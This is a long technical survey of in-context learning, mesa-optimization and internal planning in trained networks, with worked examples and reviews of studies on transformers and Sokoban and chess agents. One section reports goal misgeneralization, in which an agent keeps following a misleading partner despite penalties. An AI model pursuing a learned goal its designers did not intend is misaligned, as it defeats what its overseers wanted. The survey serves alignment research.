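A network with limited capacity might never come to memorize its training tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of training processes. Below the lower threshold, the circuit for memorizing the processes develops before the circuit for the full general rule. Between the two, the network generalizes for a while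 and then memorizes. Above the upper threshold, it seems to keep generalizing indefinitely, probably because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many individual processes.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar switch when they measured task diversity by something other than the number of tasks. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, measure diversity by how many different directions the training tasks cover, and use this to explain why simplified transformers appear to generalize beyond their training distribution.

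The general rule is Bayes-optimal if the prior is the distribution that produced the training tasks, but not if the prior covers only the training tasks themselves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) therefore suggests describing the threshold as a case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", because the training process is what fails to follow the posterior. For meta-trained agents, this means that to know which prior to expect, we need to know how long the network trained and how much it can store, as well as which tasks it trained on.

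### The agent that followed the wrong partner

Failures on new tasks can look purposeful. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert partner visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was receiving negative rewards. The researchers describe it as competently pursuing the wrong goal, which was to follow its partner.

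A prior that gives misleading partners zero probability could produce the same behavior. Suppose the agent gets a penalty at 5% of the spheres when it follows an expert, because of its own slips, and at 95% when it follows a misleading partner. Each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is misleading by 19. If the prior probability was 1 in 1,000, three penalties in a row raise it to 87%, and the agent should stop following. If the prior probability was zero, it stays at zero after any number of penalties, so an ideal agent would attribute them all to its own slips and keep following, even though its only aim is reward.

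The prior therefore explains the result as well as a wrong goal does, if training included occasional penalties. If penalties never occurred with an expert, the observations are impossible under the prior, and the Bayesian account makes no specific prediction. A simple habit of moving towards the partner would also explain the result, without any goal represented inside the network.

Adding some misleading partners to the training set would not separate the two explanations. The Bayesian agent would learn to distrust its partner, and training would also weaken a goal of following, because following would earn less reward. A better test would keep the agent's weights frozen and make the partner useless without making it misleading. The expert could lead the agent through the correct order several times and then stand in an empty corner, while the spheres still give rewards. An agent that follows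 only to learn the order should then leave the partner and continue alone, while an agent whose goal is to follow should go to the corner.

The test is fair only if training included experts that sometimes stop, so that the agent is familiar with the situation. If the agent still went to the corner, missing hypotheses about misleading partners could not explain its behavior. If it carried on alone, that would rule out the simple goal of following the partner, but not a subtler goal such as visiting the spheres in whatever order the partner showed.

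### Training agents to be cautious

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed meta-training to produce agents that treat uncertainty differently from a Bayes-optimal agent. They distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *ambiguity*, where they are not. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected return, so it is indifferent between a certain return of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1. It also treats ambiguity no differently from risk, because it acts on its prior as if the probabilities were known.

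To make agents sensitive to risk, the team let the environment respond to the agent's own value estimates during training. After each action, the program draws several possible outcomes and picks one of them in a way that approximates

ρ(o | a) ∝ T(o | a) exp(βV(o))

where T is the normal probability of outcome o after action a, and V is the value that the agent currently assigns to that outcome. If β is negative, bad outcomes become more frequent. The value of an action is then approximately its normal expected value plus β times the variance, so for a negative β the agent learns to avoid variable rewards.

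For an urn with five green marbles worth 1 each and five red marbles worth −1 each, setting β = −1 in the exact formula lowers the chance of drawing green from 50% to 12%, so the average reward in training is −0.76 instead of 0. An urn of ten red and green marbles must contain at least nine green ones for its average training reward to exceed a guaranteed 0. At test time the draws are normal again, but the frozen agent remains cautious. In the experiments, agents trained with β = −1 chose the urn with the certain reward most of the time, and agents trained with higher β took more risks. We can think of this as a deliberate mismatch between the prior and the real task, because the agent trained on worse odds than it faces at test time.

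To handle ambiguity, the agent needed a way to detect unfamiliar situations. The team first trained 20 agents with different starting weights on urns containing white, green and red marbles. These agents gave similar value estimates for familiar urns, but their estimates diverged when an urn contained a new color. The team then trained a top-level agent that received only the mean and spread of the 20 estimates for each action. Its training urns also contained blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never encountered. The top-level agent learned to avoid options on which the 20 agents disagreed when blue marbles carried a penalty, and to seek out those options when blue marbles carried a reward.

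The team tested the whole system with yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it. If blue marbles had been penalized in training, the system chose urns with more yellow marbles less often. If blue marbles had been rewarded, it chose those urns more often. A similar system in a grid world likewise collected or avoided gray marbles depending on its training. In that system, however, the top-level agent received all the individual estimates and reacted to unusual averages as well as to disagreement.

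This method relies on trained networks departing from the Bayesian ideal outside their training distribution. Twenty ideal agents that knew only the coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.5 would all predict 0.5 after 18 heads in 20 flips, so comparing their predictions would not reveal that the coin was new. Twenty trained networks might disagree, because training did little to determine their predictions for that history.

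## How does amortized inference differ from internal search?

When a frozen agent does badly on an unfamiliar task, it may be applying stored answers that no longer fit, or it may be searching for a good action with the wrong model or the wrong criterion. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which calculations the network finished during training and which it does during the task.

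### Two steps in one policy

A Bayes-adaptive policy repeats two steps. It updates its belief b with the latest action a and reward r, then picks the next action from the new belief:

- b′ = update(b, a, r)
- a′ = choose(b′)

A program can carry out either step afresh each time or amortize it. For a lever with a uniform prior, the update only adds 1 to a count, so amortizing it would save no computation. When a posterior has no simple formula, a program can fit an approximation to each new set of observations, which is slow, or use a network trained on many such cases to output an approximation immediately. For the second step, a program can likewise work through the possible futures before each action or apply a mapping it learned earlier.

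| | Choice computed afresh | Choice amortized |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief computed afresh** | Bayes' rule, then a search through possible futures | exact counts and a stored table, as in the benchmark that Mikulik and colleagues used |
| **Belief amortized** | a learned belief estimate passed to a planner | VariBAD, and RL² on the Bayesian reading |

An agent could therefore have an amortized belief and still search for its actions.

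### Three programs that play alike

Suppose a two-armed bandit has no fixed end, and each payout counts 0.75 times as much as it would have one pull earlier. If the arms are independent, always pulling the arm with the higher Gittins index is optimal. Three programs could play this game.

One program uses backward induction at run time. Before each pull, it takes the four counts of payouts and failures, applies the Bayesian recursion to all 135,751 combinations of counts that could arise over the next 40 pulls, and pulls the lever with the higher value. Pulls beyond those 40 carry only 0.001% of the total weight, so the program can choose the wrong lever only when the levers' values are almost exactly equal.

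Another program keeps the same counts but looks up each lever's Gittins index in a precomputed table. The index is 0.621 for a lever it has never tried and 0.555 for a lever with two payouts and two failures, so the program pulls the untried lever, as the backward-induction program would.

The last program is a network that has learned to map the four counts directly to a lever. Suppose it has learned to choose the optimal lever for every combination of counts that comes up.

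An observer who saw only the pulls could not tell the programs apart, but they differ in what it takes to adapt them to a new game:

| Change to the game | Backward induction | Index table | Trained map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever's payouts double in value | change one number | double that lever's index | train again |
| Later payouts lose value faster | change one number | calculate a new table | train again |
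| A third lever appears | add a branch to the recursion | use the same table | train again |
| The levers become linked | change the belief update | no such table is exact | train again |

The index-table program is hard to classify. At every pull it compares two options by score, as a small search might, but it only looks the scores up in a table, whereas the backward-induction program computes its scores from the consequences of each pull. Finding a comparison inside a network is therefore weak evidence of search unless we also know where the compared numbers come from.

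### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge describes this difference as one between *direct* and *amortized* optimization. A direct optimizer takes the situation x and solves for the best action on the spot:

a* = argmax_a U(a, x)

Here U is the score of action a in that situation. An amortized optimizer adjusts the parameters φ of a function f beforehand, so that its outputs come close to good answers across a whole set of training situations:

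φ* = argmin_φ E[loss(f_φ(x), a*)]

At run time, an amortized system only evaluates f, the function it learned in training. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the good answers, so the training algorithm uses rewards instead. A chess program that searches the tree of moves needs only the rules and enough computing time, while an amortized player has to learn from a very large number of games.

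Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to fail in different ways. With more computing time, a direct optimizer can produce behavior unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer is limited by its training data and by how well its learned function generalizes.

Other researchers objected that the two kinds are the ends of a spectrum, and Millidge expects advanced systems to combine them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, guided its search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Some systems also train the network on the search results, so that the next search starts from better guesses.

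The bandit programs can be combined in the same way, into one that looks ahead d pulls and then uses stored values for the positions it reaches. If the stored values are wrong by at most ε, the values it calculates for its options are wrong by at most 0.75ᵈ × ε, so looking eight pulls ahead cuts the largest possible error to about a tenth. As d increases from 1 to 40, the program goes from hardly searching to hardly depending on the stored values, but no particular d turns it from one kind of optimizer into the other.

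The objection is a good reason not to classify whole systems as using either amortized inference or internal search. For a particular choice, we can still ask how much of the comparison took place at run time and what the system compared.

Millidge doubted that current networks could contain powerful direct optimizers, because search normally takes many repeated steps and a network has a fixed number of layers. Some readers replied that nobody knows enough about what a direct optimizer requires to rule them out. He also mentioned a possible early example, transformers that solve regression problems given in their input. In that example, inference and optimization are hard to separate even in theory.

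### When inference is also optimization

Suppose y = wx plus noise, where w is unknown. The prior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The data are two (x, y) pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 3).

For this model, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior with the mean

(Σxy)/(1 + Σx²) = (1×2 + 2×3)/(1 + 1² + 2²) = 8/6 ≈ 1.333

Now forget about probability and look for the w that fits the data best, with a penalty for large values:

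L(w) = ½(2 − w)² + ½(3 − 2w)² + ½w²

This is the ridge regression that Raventós and colleagues used as a benchmark. The slope of L is 6w − 8, which is zero at w = 8/6. The two answers agree because L is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, apart from a constant. The penalty comes from the prior and the squared errors come from the noise.

Gradient descent finds the same number in small steps. If it starts at w = 0 and moves by 0.1 times the slope, its estimates are 0.8, 1.12, 1.248 and so on, approaching 1.333. With a step size of 1/6, it would reach the answer in one step.

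A program can also process the pairs one at a time, as the Bayesian agent did in the earlier Gaussian example. Its estimate is 1 after the first pair and 1.333 after the second. All of these methods give 4 as their final answer for y at x = 3, so we can't tell from that answer whether the program divided 8 by 6, updated a belief twice or used gradient descent.

The agreement depends on the Gaussian. In the earlier coin example, the density of the belief after two heads is highest at 1, so a program that maximized it would be certain of heads, while the correct Bayesian prediction is 0.75. We could still describe 0.75 as the result of optimization, because it minimizes −3 log p − log(1 − p). But it is easy to find a function that a given answer minimizes, so the existence of one is little evidence of how the program reached the answer, and we have to look at the program's intermediate steps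 to find out.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, did look at the steps. They began with a construction by hand. In an attention layer, each position in the input has a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Standard transformers pass the matches through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The team left it out, so that each weight is simply the product of key and query. This is *linear attention*.

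Each example supplies x as its key and y as its value, and the query is the new input, 3. With the data above, the matches are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3×2 + 6×3 = 24, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 2.4. The layer performs the same arithmetic as one step of gradient descent from zero, which gave w = 0.8 and so predicts 0.8×3 = 2.4.

The layer also changes the examples by subtracting the current prediction from each y, which leaves errors of 1.2 and 1.4. A second layer of the same kind works on these errors and adds 0.1 × (3×1.2 + 6×1.4) = 1.2 to the prediction, for a total of 3.6. A second gradient step on the squared error, without the ridge penalty, moves w from 0.8 to 1.2, which gives the same prediction. A stack of these layers can therefore carry out a series of gradient steps.

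The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, the team trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing new true weights for every problem. They compared the layer with one gradient step whose step size they had tuned for these problems. On 10,000 new problems, the two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions.

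Three further checks went beyond matching predictions. After the team corrected for an arbitrary difference in scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets worked equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. After the team reduced the step sizes of both the layer and gradient descent, applying the layer repeatedly lowered the loss just as repeated gradient descent did, even though the layer had been trained for a single pass.

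Deeper models did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the steepness of the loss in different directions, could match them. It matched a model that applied one trained layer twice very closely. Matching a model with five separate layers required tuning ten additional parameters, and averaging that model's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss. The evidence about which algorithm the models implement is therefore strongest for a single layer.

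The paper concludes that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", citing Hubinger and colleagues. It also states that this finding may explain only a limited part of in-context learning, in which a model improves from examples in its input without changing its weights.

### From regression problems to sequences

In the 2022 experiments, every training example was a regression problem, so the models almost had to learn a regression method. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained models to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest task, each item was a list of numbers, produced by multiplying the previous item by a matrix W and adding noise. They drew a new W for every sequence, so a model could not succeed by memorizing one matrix.

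They proposed that the transformer fits its own matrix Φ to the sequence so far by reducing what they call the mesa-objective:

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

The sum covers every pair of neighboring items sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ already seen. To compute it, the model must first pair neighboring items as input and target. In the trained models, the first layer's output did contain both the current item and the one before it.

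A single linear attention layer again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a deeper linear model, the team could replace the 3,200 parameters in each of a layer's parallel attention heads with an expression that has only 16, with almost no loss of accuracy. As sequences grew longer, the prediction error of standard transformers with seven softmax layers fell in nearly the same way as the error of the proposed algorithm run for seven steps. This agreement is more impressive because the team had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer.

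The evidence from inside the standard transformers is less specific. Linear decoders estimated the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as we would expect if each layer improved the fit, but many other methods could also refine the prediction from layer to layer. A second decoder estimated the inputs after a particular rescaling that the proposed algorithm requires, and it also did better in later layers. This is better evidence because fewer algorithms would produce the rescaled inputs, although the team did not report changing them inside the network to see whether the prediction changed too.

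von Oswald and colleagues also describe the learned method as maximum a posteriori inference, which means finding the point where the posterior is highest. Since they assume Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this point is also the posterior mean, as in the ridge example. The study that named a "mesa-objective" in these transformers therefore also supports a Bayesian description of them.

### Is gradient descent the right description?

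Part of the match is a mathematical identity. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review the general result. If gradient descent has trained a linear layer on inputs x₁ to x_T, the layer's output for a new input q is

y = W₀q + Σ vₜ(xₜ · q)

where W₀ is the starting weights and vₜ is the error signal from step t, scaled by the learning rate. This has the form of linear attention over the training data, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. The correspondence holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, so it can't be evidence about what a particular transformer has learned. The discovery in the 2022 experiments was that training chose keys and values that make the correspondence useful for regression.

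A single step also doesn't show which objective is being optimized. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that linear attention is also gradient descent on another function, which rewards agreement between prediction and target without measuring the error. For the two data pairs, that function is −8w, and a step of size 0.1 from zero gives w = 0.8, just as it does with the squared error. A second step gives 1.6 with this function but 1.2 with the squared error. The experiment with repeated passes through one layer could therefore distinguish the two objectives, which a single pass could not, and it favored the squared error.

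Several groups have proposed other algorithms that would still count as optimizing a fit. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues for gradient descent with a rescaled slope, which is loosely similar to GD++. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that transformers with softmax attention may classify by kernel gradient descent, which uses a measure of similarity between inputs.

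Retrieval is a more distinct alternative. An *induction head*, a circuit that researchers had found in language models, looks for earlier items that resemble the current one and copies what followed them. For x = 3 in the ridge example, this method would return a weighted average of the earlier answers 2 and 3, so it could not return 4. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the error of such averaging grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of a least-squares fit hardly changed. They could also replace any softmax layer after the first with a linear one with little loss in performance when the items had many dimensions. Retrieving the closest match depends on softmax, so this result supports the fitting account for their tasks.

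Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, question whether these findings apply to language models. They separate the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The 2022 experiments support the first claim. The 2023 sequence experiments come closer to supporting the second because they use next-item prediction, but their data are still very different from text.

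They also compared the construction with the weights of LLaMa-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a weak objection on its own, because the zeros come from storing x and y in separate slots, and a network that mixed the two across all its activations could do the same calculation with hardly any zeros. They also ask a better question: how would the network set the right step size, given that the construction divides by the number of examples, which varies from one input to the next?

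Shen and colleagues' main argument concerns the order of examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight labeled news items in ten different orders, its predictions varied with the order in a way that gradient descent's did not. The model's sensitivity to order also differed from that of two variants of gradient descent that process examples in smaller groups. In further tests, giving the model examples in its input and fine-tuning its weights on them changed its predictions in different ways.

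The results count against the strong claim that examples in a prompt change a language model's behavior exactly as fine-tuning on them would. They do not rule out that the language model runs gradient descent on a small model represented in its activations, because fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights. A language model that is sensitive to the order of its examples departs from ordinary gradient descent, but it also departs from exact Bayesian inference if the examples are independent draws from one task. In the ridge example, Bayes' rule gives 1.333 whichever pair comes first.

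### A layer with a built-in solver

The 2023 study introduced a *mesa-layer*, which finds the best fit in one go instead of approaching it over many layers. von Oswald and colleagues later made it practical for language models in their MesaNet. The layer keeps two running totals, G and H. In the ridge example, with x as the key and y as the value, they would be G = Σxy = 8 and H = Σx² = 5. For the query 3, the layer would calculate

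3 × G/(H + 1) = 3 × 8/6 = 4

G and H are sufficient statistics for the posterior over w, so one layer's memory holds the statistics of a Bayesian observer. The same layer also solves an optimization problem every time it produces an output, so it fits both readings of a meta-trained agent.

In the real layer, G and H are matrices, and division becomes a system of linear equations. The network solves it by the *conjugate gradient method*, which improves an approximate solution step by step. The billion-parameter models used 30 steps per solution during training. Allowing fewer steps at run time made predictions worse, especially late in a text. But letting each solution stop once it was accurate enough gave the same quality as 30 steps, with an average of about nine. On average, MesaNet predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer and better than other recurrent designs, though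 the transformer was better at recalling details from the input.

MesaNet's programmers built the solver into the network, so the optimizer did not arise from training. Training determines only what each layer fits, by setting the keys, the values and the strength of the penalty. Von Oswald and colleagues relate the network to mesa-optimization because training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves".

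### Fitting data and choosing outcomes

All these transformers reduce a fitting error. The candidates are values of w or Φ, and a candidate is good if it fits the data already in the input. In the maze example from the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, the candidates would be routes, and a route would be good if it led to something red.

In the bandit, a program that fits the data finds the payout probability for lever B that best explains B's record. If B has paid once in two pulls, that probability is 0.5, whether the player wants many payouts, wants few or does not care. A program that chooses outcomes predicts how many payouts will follow if it pulls B. The first program belongs to the belief update and the second to the choice of action.

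A network that minimizes a fitting error can still do harm, for instance if an agent acts on a bad prediction. But it reduces the error by changing its internal estimate, and the calculation does not rank possible futures. Turning a regression model that performs gradient descent into an agent with its own aims would also require training to produce a step that ranks actions by their consequences. The transformers in the experiments have no such step because they only predict. Whether fitting alone counts as mesa-optimization depends on how broadly one reads the 2019 definition.

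### How to tell search from amortization

Researchers can look for several signs of search in a trained agent. Each of them can mislead.

An agent that searches should often do better with more time to compute before it acts. The backward-induction program chooses better when it looks 10 pulls ahead than when it looks 2 ahead, while the trained map gains nothing from being evaluated twice. But MesaNet also benefits from more steps, and it uses them only to improve a fit. An agent might likewise use the extra time to refine its belief and then choose an action by a fixed mapping. An agent that does search may also show no benefit from extra time. With two pulls left in a bandit, there are only four cases to consider, and a program that has checked them all cannot improve. A recurrent network may be unable to use a pause if it never had one in training.

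Another sign is a record of options that the agent considered and rejected. In the earlier example with two pulls left, a searching network might briefly represent the values 1.091 for lever A and 1.106 for lever B. But a decoder could also find these numbers in a network that took them from a stored table instead of calculating them by looking ahead. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues used also trains the network to estimate its future reward, so some value estimates will be present whether or not they guide the choice. Intermediate results can also be successive versions of one estimate, like 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248, rather than a list of options. For better evidence, researchers could change a predicted consequence inside the network, such as the result of pulling B, and check whether the value of B and then the choice change accordingly. If the search is spread over many activations,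 though, they may not find anything to change.

Researchers can also try to find the objective and edit it. In the backward-induction program, the value of a payout is a single number, and changing it adjusts all later choices to fit the new value. An agent trained to reach many different targets may store its current target somewhere just as easy to edit. If researchers overwrite it, the agent will head somewhere else, even if it has only learned a separate habit for each target. A network could also search using a criterion so mixed up with its other computations that nobody can edit it cleanly.

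The last test is to change the goal from outside. Suppose researchers tell the agent to collect as few payouts as possible. A program that plans can reverse the sign of the payouts and work out a new strategy at once, whereas a mapping trained only to collect payouts will go on collecting them. The test needs a choice where the two goals favor different actions. In the example with two pulls left, the best first pull is B under both goals, because information about B is useful for avoiding payouts as well. Under the new goal, starting with B gives 0.939 expected payouts, against 1.045 for starting with A. The difference appears only at the second pull, when an agent that has just received a payout from B should stay with B under the old goal and switch to A under the new one.

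A successful switch to a new goal would still not prove that the agent searches. If training included both goals, or enough similar ones, a learned mapping could take the goal as another input and respond correctly. Failing to switch would not rule out search either. An agent that had learned to search for red things would keep searching for them after researchers started to reward blue ones, because its search criterion is fixed in its weights.

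## Do trained agents plan or search internally?

The strongest evidence that training can produce planning comes from agents that solve a box-pushing puzzle, which build a route in their hidden state and revise it before they move. But these agents see everything relevant to the task, whereas a meta-trained agent has to find out which task it is in. The evidence from meta-trained agents is weaker and starts with a much smaller game.

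### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the *two-step task* to distinguish two ways of choosing. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and raises it when a reward follows. A *model-based* learner knows where each action tends to lead and looks ahead to what it will find there.

Wang and colleagues used a version that we can picture as two buttons and two rooms. The left button leads to the green room with probability 0.75 and to the blue room with probability 0.25. The right button has the opposite odds. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The team chose the better room at random for each ten-round episode, but the buttons' odds stayed the same across episodes.

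Suppose the agent presses left, lands in the blue room, which is the rare result, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again, because left was followed by a reward. A model-based learner switches to the right button, because the reward came from the blue room and the right button leads there more often. The two kinds of learner therefore tend to react differently after rare transitions:

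| Last round | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

The frozen agent showed the model-based pattern clearly, although Wang and colleagues had trained its weights with a model-free algorithm.

### Why the pattern does not prove look-ahead

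A much simpler policy produces the same pattern. It keeps a number n, which starts at 0. It adds 1 after a payout in the green room or a failure in the blue room, and subtracts 1 after any other result. Each result multiplies or divides the odds that green is the better room by nine, so those odds are 9ⁿ to 1, and n is a sufficient statistic.

After one payout in the blue room, n is −1, and the probability that blue is the better room is 0.9. Pressing the right button then has a 66% chance of a payout, and pressing the left button has a 34% chance. The agent has no reason to explore, because results from the two rooms are equally informative. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to press left when n is positive and right when it is negative.

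A network that follows this rule switches after a rare payout without simulating where either button leads. The buttons never changed between episodes, so training could build their effects into the connection between n and the choice. Wang and colleagues point out that the pattern could have other interpretations.

Redrawing the button probabilities for each episode would make the test harder, but an agent could still pass it with a fixed mapping from a few more counts to a choice. Look-ahead is easier to distinguish from a stored mapping when the task has far more situations than an agent can encounter in training.

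### Sokoban and extra thinking time

Sokoban is such a task. The player walks around a small walled board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. Their network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has no built-in planner or model of the game. Its hidden state is arranged in grids that match the board. In the main version, three recurrent layers each run three times before every move, and the hidden state carries over to the next move.

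After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels at the easiest difficulty. An agent with a built-in module for simulating the future solved 84%. The DRC also learned faster, solving 80% after 20 million steps, compared with 21% for the agent with the simulator.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, saying that a planner should generalize to new layouts, learn from little data and benefit from more time to think. To test the effect of thinking time, they held the board still at the start of a level while the network kept running, and the agent solved considerably more levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC in much the same way and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight drop beyond 16. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the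 first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

These results show that the network does something useful while it waits, but they don't show what it does. Its hidden state might simply need a few steps to settle after a new level appears. Researchers had to look at the activations to find out.

### Reading and changing a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders to predict two things about each square of the board from the agent's hidden state at that square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each decoder had only 160 parameters, yet they did far better than similar decoders that received the board itself.

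The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the arrows predicted what it later did with steadily increasing accuracy. The agent began to benefit from waiting early in training, at about the time these arrows became readable.

The team then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the decoder's pattern for "never" to the hidden state along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. When the team changed the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random patterns of similar strength worked in 27.8% of the walking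 trials and 4.1% of the box-pushing trials.

That test used handcrafted levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding one on 24,000 positions from hard levels. Their decoder for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. When they changed the decoded direction of a box, the agent acted accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a position as a success if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own steps, the figure was only 20.7%, partly because its route matters only when it is not pushing a box. After the team stopped interfering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

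The agent also seems to have learned to delay when its plan isn't ready. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. The decoded plans were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster during them, by 0.96 percentage points per step on the team's accuracy score, compared with 0.60 in other steps. Giving the agent six steps to think at the start, without a penalty, removed about 75% of the early circles. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the path it had originally taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

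This is strong evidence that the network builds plans at run time and acts on them, but weaker evidence that it searches, because it could instead start with one rough plan and keep improving it.

### Does the agent compare plans?

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. In some of their examples, the agent seems to form a simple route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one, but this part of their evidence is qualitative.

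In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard, defining search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each, and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

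*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's weights, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, the grids that make up its hidden state, store the planned route directly. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random.

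The weights between these channels show how the route grows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Learned filters extend each route by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They shift the activation to the square that the move would lead to, so they contain part of a model of the game.
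3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters pass back along the route until it fades.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each inhibits the other, and the stronger one wins.

The team demonstrated the last step on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the team cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. They found the same filters and competition in four other networks trained from different random starts.

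The network can therefore represent several routes at once, drop those that run into obstacles and choose among the rest. But the activations don't represent a route's length, although the training reward penalizes every step. The agent tends to take the shorter route because that route is usually the first to connect a box with a target. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

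The agent's method can still count as search without route lengths. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, extends all routes at the same pace and also finds the shortest one without comparing their lengths. The agent doesn't predict the total reward of each complete plan, but it still generates alternatives and tests them against the layout of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer.

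Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried something close to a replication. They gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, without the answers or web access. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original 11 findings. The research agents did better at decoding plans than at changing them, and did not find that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends. These results give the original study limited support, because Chung was also an author of that study and it may have been in the training data of the language models behind the research agents.

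### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches the tree of moves. The network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass through its layers. Researchers studied the network in this mode to see whether it looks ahead without the search program.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found three signs that it does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later repeated the tests and explain how they work. They use puzzles with a single best line of play, such as a sacrifice, the opponent's reply and a checkmate:

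- **Replacing activations:** The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Researchers change the position slightly, for example by adding a piece, and copy the resulting activations for one square into the original run. Squares where later moves of the best line will land have an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
- **Cutting a connection:** Some parts of the network carry information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cutting that single link can make the correct first move much less likely.
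- **Decoding:** A simple decoder can predict the third move, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

The choice of the first move thus depends on information about a later one. This doesn't show that the network searches, because it might recognize a familiar combination as a whole without considering any other. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play and processes information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

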